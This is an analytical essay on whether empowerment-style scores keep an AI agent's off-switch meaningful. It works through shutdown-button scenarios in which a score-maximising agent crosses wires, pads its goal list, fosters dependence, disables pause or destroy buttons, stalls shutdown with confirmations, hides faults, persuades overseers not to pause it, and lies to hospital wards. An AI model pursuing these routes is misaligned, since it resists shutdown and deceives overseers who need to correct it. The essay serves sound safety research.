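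However, the adjusted interface tended to settle on one of two rotations, giving either an ordinary mouse or one that moved the cursor in exactly the opposite direction. Reddy and colleagues explain that people find a full reversal easy to understand and correct for. That is fine when the task is to reach a target on a screen. The equivalent on the control panel is swapping "continue" and "shut down". A practised overseer could learn this too, but a new overseer, or a practised one in a panic, would get the opposite of what they wanted. The repaired score would do little to discourage the swap.

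The repair also depends on the overseer noticing that something is wrong. An overseer might always press "shut down" when a warning light comes on, but be unable to see that the agent keeps running. Because they haven't found out about the wiring, it doesn't confuse them, and their commands are perfectly predictable from the situation. The added term is then as high as it would be on a panel whose buttons do what their labels say.

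Designers must also choose how long after a command to measure its effects. In the recorded spacecraft data, one assistant prevented crashes by ignoring many of the user's commands. Its score was strongly negatively correlated with success when effects were measured one step ahead, but positively correlated when they were measured at the end of the episode, up to a thousand steps later. The correlation changed because a user whose craft hasn't crashed can still influence where it lands. Reddy and colleagues call this choice the main limit on how generally their method applies. It also creates a problem for oversight, because the longer delay needed to correctly credit a helpful assistant for overriding its user makes the score less sensitive to an agent that ignores a button press now.

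### What each score assumes about the person

Crossed wires are one case of a wider problem with channel capacity. The formula uses the best pattern of actions from everything the overseer could physically do, including actions the overseer doesn't know about. Suppose the agent replaces the shutdown button with a terminal command that it never mentions to anyone. The overseer could physically type the command, so the capacity is still 2 bits.

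Heitzig and Potham consider a single choice in which every outcome is a possible goal and the person always picks the action most likely to achieve their goal. In this case, with $\zeta = 1$, individual power is at least as large as channel capacity. This may not hold if the person makes mistakes, so Heitzig and Potham describe channel capacity as corresponding to fully rational people.

Individual power is the obvious candidate for a fix because it depends on whether a person would actually reach each goal. The human model predicts this, so it has to describe what the overseer believes about the buttons. The table gives scores for four panels, with $\zeta = 2$ and no discount, under one human model in which the overseer knows the true wiring and another in which the overseer relies on the labels.

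| State of the panel | Channel capacity | Individual power, overseer knows the wiring | Individual power, overseer relies on the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wired as labelled | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| "Shut down" and "continue" swapped | 2 bits | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Every label wrong | 2 bits | 2 bits | minus infinity |
| Labels blank, so that an overseer who relies on them guesses | 2 bits | 2 bits | −2 bits |

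If the human model assumes that the person knows everything about the panel, the wiring affects individual power no more than it affects channel capacity. The drop to minus infinity in Proposition 3 depends on the person continuing to press the same buttons. A goal-based score therefore detects crossed wires only if its human model includes the overseer's mistaken belief about the panel.

A reasonably accurate human model has benefits. Heitzig and Potham's model can include how people adapt to the agent's past actions and to what they expect it to do next. In Proposition 9 they show that when a fully rational person is unsure how the agent will behave, the agent generally raises its score by committing openly to a course of action, because the person can then plan around it. An agent maximising channel capacity has no such reason to explain itself. Under a suitable human model, telling the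 overseer about the terminal command would raise individual power but would not change channel capacity.

Another benefit is that the agent may check an order before acting on it. Proposition 8 covers a person who wants one of two things done and gives the wrong answer with probability $\epsilon$ each time the agent asks. The agent chooses how many matching answers to require, and starts again whenever the answers conflict. When $\epsilon$ is 10 per cent and the discount is 0.99 per step, the agent does best to require two matching answers. The person then gets the wrong result about 1.2 per cent of the time instead of 10 per cent.

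This protection disappears if the model flatters the person. An agent that assumes an error rate of one in a thousand scores highest by obeying immediately, since another question seems to add only delay. If the real error rate is 10 per cent, one order in ten goes wrong, and the agent computes a success rate of 99.9 per cent. (The figures for the wrong model, and for how often orders go wrong, follow from Heitzig and Potham's equations but are not in their paper.)

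### When the model of the overseer is wrong

The menu problem from the previous section shows how damaging such errors can be. Suppose the real overseer has an accuracy $\beta_h$ of 3, but the agent may assume a different value when it picks the menu size. The table uses $\zeta = 2$, and its figures again come from applying Heitzig and Potham's formulas.

| Accuracy the agent assumes | Options it offers | Individual power it computes | Individual power of the real overseer | How often the real overseer gets the intended option |
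|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 147 | 5.22 bits | 1.10 bits | 12% |
| 3 (correct) | 19 | 2.40 bits | 2.40 bits | 53% |
| 1 | 2 | 0.10 bits | 0.86 bits | 95% |

An agent that overrates the overseer offers 147 options and calculates a very high score. The plain four-button panel would have given the overseer 1.60 bits, so the change has made things worse even by the score's own formula. The table also shows that telling the agent to assume people are bad at choosing is not a safe fix, because an agent that assumes an accuracy of 1 has a reason to remove two of the four buttons.

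Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees apply to the actual person only as far as their model of that person is accurate. They suggest refining the model through interaction and proving a limit on its error. Because of Goodhart's law, that limit would have to hold in every situation the agent could bring about, not just on average.

Heitzig and Potham sketch a more realistic human model in an appendix. It mixes habitual behaviour with deliberate but imperfect choice, and the accuracy of the deliberate part can vary with the situation. They point out that this would give the agent an incentive to create situations in which people choose more accurately. That could be very useful, since the agent might slow down before an important decision or remove distractions. But they suggest estimating accuracy from observations, and the agent could benefit from any flaw in the estimate.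 For example, if consistency were counted as skill, an overseer who approves every request without reading it would be rated highly accurate.

### Convenient models

Heitzig and Potham's warning about "wishful thinking" covers this kind of failure. They single out the human model, but think "convenient" errors could also come from the world model's training, its level of detail, and the choice of possible goals. They present these as scenarios to investigate, and report no experiment in which one occurred. They call for independent red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to break the whole approach.

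Training could teach an agent to believe that the control panel's shutdown button works when it doesn't, if the reward that improves the agent's decisions also adjusts its beliefs. Repairing the button would raise the score too, but changing the belief takes less effort. A designer can prevent this by training the agent's world model only to make accurate predictions, not to raise the score.

The agent's actions affect what data it collects. If the off-switch is broken, an agent that arranges its work so that nobody ever tests the switch will never collect evidence of the fault. Its model can then fit all the available data and still be wrong about whether the switch works. Heitzig and Potham raise the related difficulty that using a prediction to make decisions can change the events it predicts. They suggest that using the model to predict what would happen if the agent acted differently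 might help.

The world model's level of detail matters even if all its predictions are correct. Suppose it has a single state, "stopped", that covers both an agent that has stopped everywhere and an agent whose main program has ended while a copy runs on another machine. The model correctly predicts that pressing the button leads to "stopped", so the overseer's capability for that goal is 1, and the formula cannot account for what the copy is doing.

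### Goals that a dead button can satisfy

Even when the human model and the world model are perfect, the choice of goals can keep the score from showing that a shutdown button no longer works. Suppose the list contains "the shutdown button is pressed" instead of "the agent has stopped". If the agent cuts the button's wire, the overseer can still press the button, so the capability for this goal is 1 and the score stays at 2 bits. With "the agent has stopped" on the list, cutting the wire would lower the score by 0.42 bits. If all four goals describe button presses, the agent can cut every wire and still score 2 bits.

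A designer is unlikely to write a list this crude by hand, but similar goals could get in because they are easy to check. A computer can easily check that someone has pressed a button, filed a request or received a confirmation message, but checking that an agent has stopped everywhere is much harder. Including both kinds of goal doesn't solve the problem. If the list has "the button is pressed" as a fifth goal, cutting the wire lowers the measure by only 0.32 bits.

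Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the list from what large language models have learned about states of the world and human goals in general. The list would then depend on how finely the language model divides up those states and goals, and one of their examples shows how the overseer could lose an off-switch as a result.

In that example the agent has a limited number of buttons and labels each one with a policy it promises to follow. It chooses the set of policies that best covers the goal list, much as a statistician groups scattered points into a few clusters. Suppose there are four buttons, and the list has four jobs, each with ten possible deadlines, plus shutdown. Doing a job promptly meets all ten of its deadlines. Four job buttons therefore cover 40 goals and score 5.32 bits, whereas three job buttons and a shutdown button cover 31 goals and score 4.95. The agent would leave shutdown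 off the panel, although every label on it is true. (The example is Heitzig and Potham's, and the numbers are added here.)

The problem is worse if the agent can edit the list of goals. Attainment capability is 1 for any goal that already holds, even if the overseer had no part in achieving it. If the agent adds 96 always-true conditions to the four original goals, the score rises from 2 bits to 6.64. Cutting the shutdown wire then lowers the score by only about 0.014 bits instead of 0.42, because shutdown is now one goal in a hundred. Heitzig and Potham's axioms ensure that unreachable goals add nothing to the score, but none of them prevents goals that are bound to be met from adding to it.

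Ruiz-Serra and colleagues assume for their main theorem that no course of events satisfies two goals at once. Requiring this of the list would prevent the padding, since a condition that always holds would overlap with every other goal. It would not prevent the dead button, because pressing "shut down" and pressing "continue" can still be separate goals.

Heitzig and Potham's alternative of making every state a goal doesn't solve the cut-wire problem either if the world model records which button the overseer pressed. "Shutdown pressed, agent running" and "continue pressed, agent running" then count as different states. The overseer can still reach four different states by pressing the four buttons, so the score is the same whether the wire is intact or cut. Cutting the wire doesn't change channel capacity in such a model either. The earlier figure of 1.58 bits for a disconnected shutdown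 button assumed that the model describes only what the agent does.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues have announced a companion manuscript on how an agent can game the choice of goal list, and on an architectural fix. Meanwhile, a designer can at least write the list in terms of what the agent does and store it where the agent can't change it. Someone would still need to press the button occasionally and check, using equipment the agent doesn't control, that the agent has stopped. This test would reveal a cut wire unless the agent can tell when it is being tested and reconnect the wire in time.

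## An off-switch that stays easy to press but becomes costly to use

An overseer who presses the shutdown button once a month and checks that the agent has stopped will find out if the button has stopped working. The test does not show whether leaving the agent off would do serious harm. Suppose the agent runs a hospital's prescription service. During a one-minute test, the pharmacists wait for the service to come back. If they have forgotten how to run it themselves, a long shutdown would leave patients without medicines.

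Four facts about a switch matter to the overseer: how much effort it takes to press, whether it stops the agent, what the overseer loses by using it, and whether the overseer can tell when to use it. Both scores fall if the switch stops working, and individual power also falls if pressing it takes so much effort that people fail or are slow. But if the goal list contains only the panel's four results, neither score depends on what the overseer loses in a shutdown or on whether the overseer can tell when one is needed. The panel will therefore keep scoring 2 bits if the agent leaves the button within reach and correctly wired, even while the agent makes shutdown ruinous and hides the warning signs.

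### What dependence costs the agent

A designer can expand the goal list to include how shutdown affects the service. Combining each of the panel's four results with "the service runs" or "the service fails" gives eight goals, one of which is "the agent is shut down and the service runs". If the overseer can reach all eight for certain, individual power is $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. Once the pharmacists can no longer work without the agent, that goal becomes impossible, leaving seven, and the score falls to $\log_2 7 \approx 2.81$ bits.

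The agent has lost 0.19 bits. It can recover this by adding a trivial on/off switch, provided the switch's two positions are also on the goal list. The overseer can then reach 14 combinations, which score 3.81 bits. That is 0.81 bits more than at the start, even though the hospital can no longer do without the agent. Channel capacity gives the same figures when the eight results are distinguishable, and it doesn't require the new switch to be on any list.

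The loss also doesn't depend on how important the service is. A prescription service and a coffee machine each count for 0.19 bits if they stop working when the agent does. With $n$ services that all fail on shutdown, the overseer could once reach $4\times 2^n$ goals and can now reach $3\times 2^n+1$. The loss grows with $n$ but never exceeds 0.42 bits, which is what the agent would lose by disconnecting the button on the original panel.

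An agent can also raise its score by making people depend on it, without adding any trivial options. Suppose the pharmacists run the service by hand and can keep it going 80 per cent of the time, whatever the agent is doing. Four goals require the service to run, and the other four require it to fail, which anyone can bring about with certainty. With $\zeta = 2$, individual power is $\log_2\big(4\times(0.8^2+1)\big) \approx 2.71$ bits. The agent then takes over the service and runs it perfectly whenever the agent is switched on, and the pharmacists lose their skills. Seven goals are now certain and one is impossible, so the score rises to 2.81 bits, even though the chance of keeping the service going through a shutdown has dropped from 80 per cent to zero.

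The agent would score higher still, at 2.93 bits, if it took over and the pharmacists kept their old skills. It would accept a fall in the service's reliability to about 89 per cent if regular drills preserved those skills. So this goal list gives the agent a reason to keep people in practice, but the gain is only 0.13 bits, and it disappears if the designer lists just the four original goals.

### Do people lose skills they hand over?

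Some evidence comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors who regularly used such software performed without it. According to a summary by HMP Global Learning Network, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of unassisted colonoscopies before the software arrived and in 22.4 per cent afterwards, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31 per cent lower.

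The study was observational, so something other than the software may have caused the fall. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived, and that the extra workload could have affected the doctors. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) concludes that existing studies do not establish how large or lasting such losses are.

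A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill among 13 doctors who performed 5,013 colonoscopies at three Norwegian clinics. Each doctor worked without the AI software, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

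| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the software was removed than before it was introduced. However, three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and ordinary learning over roughly two years could have hidden a loss of skill. The experienced doctors did not measurably improve with the software, so they may never have come to rely on it.

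The two studies also tested unassisted work at different times. Budzyń and colleagues tested it while the doctors were still using AI on other patients, and Pedersen and colleagues tested it after removing the software. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once the AI is gone. If so, an overseer who shuts an agent down in an emergency does it when unaided skill is at its lowest, and the prospect of later recovery is little help in deciding whether to shut the agent down now.

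These results make it plausible that people's abilities decline even when the machine isn't trying to weaken them. They are little help in predicting how far the decline would go if an agent ran a whole service, because a doctor whose software marks polyps still performs the examination. Neither study involved an agent rewarded for human power.

### An agent that chooses whether people can stop it

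Dependence also affects whether the agent leaves its off-switch connected. In Proposition 10, Heitzig and Potham analyse an agent with a pause button, whose effect the overseer can reverse, and a destroy button, whose effect is permanent. While the agent is active, it can enable or disable either button.

The overseer has $y$ bits of power from other activities when the agent is helping and a smaller amount, $x$, when it isn't. The difference $y-x$ is the overseer's dependence on the agent. Each enabled button adds 1 bit of power by giving the overseer one more yes-or-no choice.

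| State of the agent | No buttons enabled | Pause enabled | Both enabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | $y$ | $y+1$ | $y+2$ |
| Paused | – | $x+1$ | $x+2$ |
| Destroyed | $x$ | – | – |

The agent assumes that at each step the overseer will want it paused with probability $p$ and will destroy it with probability $q$, whenever the buttons allow. It always takes the action with the highest long-term score, and it discounts the future by a factor $\gamma_r$ per step. Heitzig and Potham compare what happens if it permanently disables both buttons, enables only pause, or enables both. When $x$ and $y$ are large, enabling pause is better than disabling everything if

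$$p\,\gamma_r\,(y-x) < 1$$

A pause button adds 1 bit all the time but costs $y-x$ bits whenever the overseer uses it, so the agent keeps it only if pauses are rare or dependence is small. Enabling the destroy button as well is better than enabling pause alone if

$$q\,\gamma_r\,\big(1+(y-x)(1-\gamma_r p)\big) < 1-\gamma_r$$

The right-hand side is small for an agent that cares about the distant future, because destruction removes its help for good. In a simulation with $y=100$, $x=90$ and $\gamma_r=0.99$, the agent enabled pause but disabled destroy when $p$ was below about 1/11 and $q$ was not negligible. Heitzig and Potham conclude that in most settings the agent disables the destroy button and leaves the pause button enabled, unless it expects too much pausing or destruction, or dependence is too large. In their 2025 paper, they likewise warned that an agent which considers itself "very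 empowering" might disable even the pause button.

The second inequality implies that, with $\gamma_r = 0.99$, even an agent that contributes nothing to the overseer's power (zero dependence) would still disable its destroy button if it expected the overseer to press it on more than about 1 per cent of steps. This is because the formula gives the overseer a higher power score for having a destroy button, but destroying the agent uses up both buttons, which counts as a loss of 2 bits.

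The appendix also makes the agent look more tolerant of pausing than the paper's own scoring formula implies. It gives a state with power $I$ a value of $-I^{\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is negative. The formula for long-term power instead gives $-2^{\alpha I}$, which penalises low power much more heavily. With $\alpha=-1$, the condition for keeping the pause button becomes

$$p\,\gamma_r\,\big(2^{\,y-x}-1\big) < 1$$

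The table compares the two conditions at $\gamma_r=0.99$. The figures in the last column are not in the paper.

| Dependence, $y-x$ | Most pausing the agent accepts, by the appendix's approximation | Most pausing it accepts, by the long-term formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 51% of steps | 34% of steps |
| 5 bits | 20% | 3.3% |
| 10 bits | 10% | 0.1% |
| 20 bits | 5% | 0.0001% |

With ten bits of dependence, the agent multiplies the number of goals the overseer can reach by about a thousand. Under the long-term formula, such an agent would disable its pause button if it expected to be paused for more than about one step in a thousand. Heitzig and Potham's general conclusion still holds after the correction, but much smaller amounts of dependence now count as "too large".

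### Is blocking the button a way of protecting people?

Heitzig and Potham reply that the agent refuses to be paused or destroyed only when refusing increases total human power as their formula measures it. They write of this and several other side effects that "it is not clear whether they should be considered undesirable or not". The argument has some force. If a hospital depends on an agent to keep ventilators running, an instant pause could kill people, and a careless overseer might press the button without knowing that.

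But the argument assumes that the agent has measured human power correctly, and a main reason for having an off-switch is that the agent may have measured it wrongly. Suppose the agent believes it is adding 10 bits of human power when it is leaking patient records, and the overseer notices the leak and starts pausing it. The model treats $p$ only as the frequency of pauses, so more pausing gives the agent more reason to disable the button and no reason to suspect that it is doing harm.

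A further problem arises if the agent can influence how much people depend on it, which the model rules out by holding $x$ and $y$ fixed. While the pause button works and the overseer sometimes uses it, the long-term score depends partly on $x$, so the agent has a reason to keep people capable without it. Once the agent disables both buttons, the score depends only on $y$. The agent can then let $x$ fall to nothing without lowering its score, and the larger gap between $x$ and $y$ makes it even less willing to enable pausing again. Dependence could therefore become self-sustaining once it passed the threshold.

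A designer could wire the pause button so that the agent cannot disable it, but this wouldn't ensure that the pharmacists could manage without the agent during a shutdown. The agent may still let their skills decay because doing so frees their time for something that scores higher.

### When confirmation protects the overseer and when it obstructs

An agent can also leave the button connected but ask "are you sure?". As Proposition 8 showed, it does best to require two matching orders when the overseer's error rate $\epsilon$ is 10 per cent and the discount $\gamma_h$ is 0.99. If it requires $k$, the overseer's attainment capability for the intended result is

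$$C_k=\frac{\gamma_h^k(1-\epsilon)^k}{1-\gamma_h^k\big(1-(1-\epsilon)^k-\epsilon^k\big)}$$

The top of the fraction is the discounted chance that the overseer gives the right order $k$ times running. The bottom allows for restarts after conflicting orders. At those settings, capability is 0.891 if the agent obeys at once, 0.964 if it requires two orders, and 0.958 if it requires three. (The 2025 paper said that the agent would ask back twice, which would mean three orders.)

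Asking for confirmation makes sense when an order is hard to undo and delay does little harm, as with deleting an archive. It makes less sense for an emergency stop, where the main danger is delay. If the agent requires two orders, the overseer gets the intended result in the first round only 81 per cent of the time. If the agent instead acted on any single press of "pause", and a mistaken press let it carry on, the overseer could press again and would succeed within two steps 99 per cent of the time. A mistaken pause is also easy to reverse.

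The formula can represent urgency only through the discount factor $\gamma_h$. At a 10 per cent error rate, the agent should ask for confirmation if $\gamma_h$ is above about 0.94 and obey immediately if it is lower. But Heitzig and Potham use one discount factor for all of a person's goals, so a value that suits archive deletion also makes the agent question an emergency stop. The problem gets worse as $\gamma_h$ rises to represent more patience, and at $\gamma_h = 0.9999$ the agent requires four matching orders.

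Proposition 8 leaves out another incentive to delay. Heitzig and Potham note that waiting before an irreversible action preserves the overseer's power, because they can still change their mind. The proposition sets $\gamma_r=0$, so the agent ignores all power after the present moment. An agent that also valued future power would earn reward for each extra step in which the overseer still has the choice. Heitzig and Potham expect it to obey eventually, since an overseer whose orders never take effect has no power over the result, but a delayed shutdown may come too late.

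A designer could instead require the agent to obey "pause" on the first press but ask for confirmation before destruction, deletion or resuming work. This treats reversible and irreversible actions differently, so someone has to decide in advance which are which. Even a pause can be irreversible, as it is for a patient whose ventilator controller is paused.

### Knowing when to press

Even a cheap and reliable switch is useless to an overseer who doesn't realise that something has gone wrong. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, separate the conditions for useful shutdown more carefully than either power score does. In their model the agent acts first, the human then decides whether to request a shutdown, and the agent decides whether to comply. They call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

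$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Obedience:}\quad & P(S=0\mid \mathrm{do}(H=0))=1\\
\text{Vigilance:}\quad & \mathbb{E}[U\mid o]<\mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}\mid o]\ \Rightarrow\ H=0\\
\text{Caution:}\quad & \mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}]\ge 0
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $H=0$ is a request to shut down, and $S=0$ means that the agent and any agents it has created have stopped. The variable $U$ is how good the outcome is for the human, with zero being neutral, and $U_{S=0}$ is what $U$ would be if the agent were shut down. What the human knows when deciding is $o$.

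Obedience requires that a shutdown request always works. Vigilance requires the human to request shutdown whenever the available information implies that stopping would be better than continuing. The agent has to ensure this, for instance by not deceiving the human. Caution requires that shutting down does not leave the human below the neutral level. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent meeting all three conditions gives the human a non-negative expected outcome.

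The caution condition closes a loophole in the first two conditions. Suppose the overseer loses 10 units if the agent continues and 50 if it is shut down. A well-informed overseer lets it continue. The agent would obey a shutdown order and has hidden nothing, so it meets the first two conditions. But it has made itself indispensable, which leaves the overseer with two bad options.

Some definitions of human control do not rule this out. Non-obstruction, which Turner proposed, requires that the human do at least as well with the agent running as with it shut down, even if the human wanted something different. Carey and Everitt prove that, across all changes in the human's wishes and behaviour that leave vigilance intact, non-obstruction is equivalent to obedience plus vigilance, with no requirement of caution. An agent that leaves the human 10 units worse off while running therefore passes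 if shutting it down would leave them 50 units worse off.

Individual power with the original four goals corresponds roughly to obedience, because "the agent is shut down" is one of the goals. The formula doesn't measure whether the overseer would recognise a situation that called for a shutdown, so the agent can hide its faults without lowering the score. This is separate from the problem of the agent persuading the overseer never to want a shutdown.

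A richer goal list can reward the overseer's vigilance, but only weakly. Suppose the agent has a 5 per cent chance of developing a serious fault, and the designer adds a fifth goal, that the agent runs if it is sound and stops if it is faulty. An overseer who can see the fault achieves this goal every time, while one who can't does best to let the agent run, which succeeds 95 per cent of the time. With $\zeta=2$, hiding every fault lowers the score from $\log_2 5$ to $\log_2(4+0.95^2)$, a loss of 0.03 bits. The agent loses less by hiding a rarer fault, however much damage the fault would do.

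Carey and Everitt's conditions would be a better target, but they are hard to use because vigilance and caution both refer to $U$, the human's true values. A designer who knew $U$ could tell the agent to maximise it and would have much less need for an off-switch.

Carey and Everitt suggest approximations. AI advisers could debate an agent's plans in front of the overseer, the agent could explain the consequences of its plans, and tools that inspect its internal workings could help detect lies. To encourage caution, a designer could penalise large or irreversible effects. Carey and Everitt expect some existing methods to fall short, because their own guarantee requires the overseer to be vigilant with probability one.

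They also argue that shutdown needs a better definition. Abruptly switching off a system that manages an electricity network may be dangerous. They write that shutdown should ideally end the agent's influence and "responsibly return control back to the user". For the hospital, this would mean handing the prescription service to people who can run it. But a handover takes time, and an agent that controls its own handover could drag it out, so the overseer would still want a separate button that stops the agent immediately.

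### Planning for an agent that fails or turns hostile

Heitzig and Potham sketch a fix in an appendix but do not test it. The designer alters the agent's world model so that, at every step, the agent expects a small chance of breaking down and doing nothing, either temporarily or permanently. An agent that plans for this has a reason to make sure people can manage without it.

The arithmetic is encouraging. Suppose the overseer has 4 bits of power with the agent and 2 bits without it, and the discount is 0.99. Heitzig and Potham recommend a breakdown rate above $1-\gamma_r$, which is 1 per cent here, so take 2 per cent per step, with every breakdown permanent. The agent then tries to reduce a quantity proportional to

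$$2^{-4}+\frac{0.99\times 0.02}{1-0.99}\times 2^{-2}\approx 0.06+0.50$$

The first term comes from time with a working agent and the second from time after a breakdown. Almost nine-tenths of the total depends on how people fare alone, so the agent should put most of its effort into preserving their skills and equipment. (This calculation, like those that follow, uses Heitzig and Potham's formula with its inequality and uncertainty parameters set to 1.)

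The repair works on dependence and affects the pause button only indirectly. For any given $x$ and $y$, the condition under which the agent allows pauses barely changes, because a breakdown is equally likely whether or not the button is enabled. The button becomes safer only if the agent reduces the gap between $x$ and $y$.

An agent could also make the overseer seem independent of it by building a second agent that takes over the prescriptions when the first one breaks down. The overseer's power after a breakdown would then look high, though the pharmacists still couldn't run the service. Carey and Everitt's definition of shutdown excludes this by requiring any agents the first one has created to stop too, and the breakdown in the world model would have to stop them as well. Trivial options also remain a problem, because lamps that work without the agent raise $x$ if lamp colours are on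 the goal list.

Heitzig and Potham's second suggestion is to make the agent expect that it may become permanently corrupt and start reducing human power. An agent that is not yet corrupt would then want people to have protection against its later self. In the appendix, they calculate this by reversing the sign of human power while the agent is corrupt, and the sign of the long-term score at the moment it becomes corrupt.

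The calculation goes wrong as written because the long-term score adds up the whole future instead of averaging it. At a discount of 0.99, an endless future in which the overseer has 0 bits of power gets a long-term score of $-\log_2 100\approx -6.64$. Reversing the sign turns this into $+6.64$, the score a sound agent would get by keeping the overseer at 13.3 bits for ever. The agent would therefore score its own corruption as a good outcome. A simple correction is to predict that the corrupt agent will minimise human power, but to score the overseer's situation during that period with the ordinary formula.

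With that correction, the repair can make an agent keep its destroy button. In one example, an overseer has 4 bits of power under a sound agent, 2 bits with no agent and 0 bits under a corrupt one. The sound agent must either remove the button permanently or build it so that neither the sound agent nor its corrupt self can disable it. The overseer presses the button on 0.1 per cent of steps while the agent is sound. Having the button earns no credit by itself in this example.

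| What the agent expects | Change in long-term score from keeping the button |
|---|---|
| It will never become corrupt | −0.35 bits |
| 0.1% chance of corruption per step; the overseer notices and then presses on 10% of steps | +0.57 bits |
| 0.1% chance of corruption per step; the overseer can't tell and still presses on 0.1% of steps | −0.03 bits |

The agent keeps the button only if it expects the overseer to notice the corruption. If it has already hidden the warning signs, or if it underestimates how alert the overseer is, it has a reason to remove the button. The repair does reward the agent for helping the overseer spot corruption, because the button is worth more when people use it at the right time. But a corrupted agent might stop helping, so the overseer would need a source of information that the corrupted agent can't control.

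The assumed rate of corruption also matters a great deal, and nobody has data to estimate it from. In this example, if the agent had no destroy button and expected corruption on more than about 0.25 per cent of steps, it would do best to shut itself down at once. At a rate of zero, it removes the button. A designer would have to pick a rate high enough that the agent doesn't trust itself too much, but low enough that it doesn't refuse to run.

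## Shaping what overseers want so that they never use the switch

An overseer may never press the shutdown button even if it works, the service would survive without the agent, and they can see clearly what has gone wrong. Suppose the overseer of the control panel intends on Monday to shut the agent down. The agent talks with them that evening, and by Tuesday they would rather keep it running. Every button still does what its label says, so the panel scores 2 bits on both days.

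### Why changing the overseer's mind costs nothing

Heitzig and Potham designed their measure of individual power to ignore which goal a person actually holds. If an agent shapes what its overseer wants so that they never choose to stop it, the score doesn't change, because an overseer who did want to stop it could still press "shut down" and succeed.

Channel capacity also doesn't depend on how often the overseer uses the switch. People may leave a good agent running for good reasons, and the score shouldn't fall when they do. But the score stays the same even if the agent has persuaded the overseer to be content.

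A designer could make the measure depend on the overseer's habits again by scoring plain mutual information. Persuading someone who uses all four buttons equally to press only "continue" would then lower the agent's score by 2 bits. However, for the overseer in the earlier example who nearly always presses "continue", the score is only 0.24 bits, and the agent could raise it to 2 by making them choose at random.

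Harms had the same problem with the formal power metric that Potham and Harms cite. When he based the metric on the values people probably have, the agent could score higher by making those values more random. He switched to a fixed distribution of values that the agent cannot affect. This removes the reward for making people's values more random, but he acknowledges that empowerment alone still gives the agent no reason to avoid brainwashing them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also fix the probability of each goal before the interaction begins, so their theorems about goal revelation do not cover an agent that changes what people want.

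Some ways of interfering with an overseer's mind do lower individual power. If the agent convinces the overseer that the shutdown button doesn't work, even an overseer who wanted a shutdown wouldn't bother to press it. An accurate model of the human then gives that goal a capability of 0, and the score falls to 1.58 bits.

Dulling the overseer's attention costs the agent something too, provided the human model allows for habit. Suppose the agent asks for approval so often that the overseer presses "continue" without thinking 30 per cent of the time, whatever they want. The other three capabilities drop to 0.7, and with $\zeta = 2$ the score falls to $\log_2(1+3\times 0.7^2) \approx 1.30$ bits. An agent that instead convinces the overseer that stopping it would be a mistake loses nothing. (These figures apply Heitzig and Potham's formula and are not in their paper.)

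### What an unused button is worth

In the cases so far, persuading the overseer doesn't affect the agent's reward, but it increases that reward when the reward covers the future and the overseer has less power while the agent is paused.

Suppose the overseer has 3 bits of power while the agent runs and 2 bits during a pause, and pauses take up 20 per cent of the time. The average score is $0.8\times 3+0.2\times 2 = 2.8$ bits. If the agent makes the overseer never want to pause it, the average rises to 3.0 bits.

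This is a simplified inference from Heitzig and Potham's pause-button model, and they do not draw it themselves. They treat the chance of a pause as given, so the agent in their proof can respond to the overseer's wishes but cannot change them. The table adds the option of disabling the button, which removes 1 bit of choice. Its last column uses their long-term formula, with the inequality and uncertainty parameters set to 1, and gives the result as the constant level of power that would be equally good.

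| What the agent does | Time paused | Average power | Long-term formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disables the pause button | 0% | 2.0 bits | 2.0 bits |
| Leaves it enabled | 20% | 2.8 bits | 2.74 bits |
| Leaves it enabled and removes the wish to press it | 0% | 3.0 bits | 3.0 bits |

Persuasion scores best because the agent gets credit for a working button and avoids the loss that comes when someone presses it. The advantage grows as the overseer depends more on the agent. If the overseer lost 5 bits from a pause instead of 1, removing the wish to pause would gain 1 bit on the average-power measure and 2.85 bits on the long-term formula. An agent this useful might otherwise disable its button. Once it can talk people out of pausing, it has good reason to leave the button connected, pass every test of the wiring and appear fully correctable.

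Whether Heitzig and Potham's agent would notice this opportunity depends on whether it knows how often people hold each goal, which they leave open. Their human model covers only what a person would do for each possible goal, and that isn't enough to predict how often a pause will happen.

A designer could give every goal the same fixed weight. Changing people's goals would then not affect the agent's predictions, so it would have no reason to try. But the predictions would be badly wrong. With the panel's four goals weighted equally, the agent would expect to spend a quarter of its time stopped, however rarely anyone stops it. By the corrected condition in the previous section, an agent with that expectation would disable a pause button once people depended on it by more than about 2.3 bits. Accurate weights avoid this mistake, but persuasion can change them, so the agent could gain by changing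 people's goals.

### Lies about what other people will do

Heitzig and Potham admit that their agent might deceive people about one another. They hypothesize, without a proof or an experiment, that it will create false beliefs about how others will behave when true beliefs would leave everybody less able to reach their goals.

Suppose ten hospital wards could keep a paper backup of prescriptions, but only if all ten took part. Each ward will join if it expects the other nine to, but each expects them not to. The agent falsely tells every ward that the rest have signed up. All ten join, the backup works, and the hospital can then stop the agent safely. The lie has increased human power by any reasonable measure, so it is hard to discourage with a score based on human power.

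As a remedy, Heitzig and Potham suggest subtracting a penalty that grows with the gap between what people believe about each other's behaviour and what the agent's own model predicts. The agent would then do better to share its model than to lie about it.

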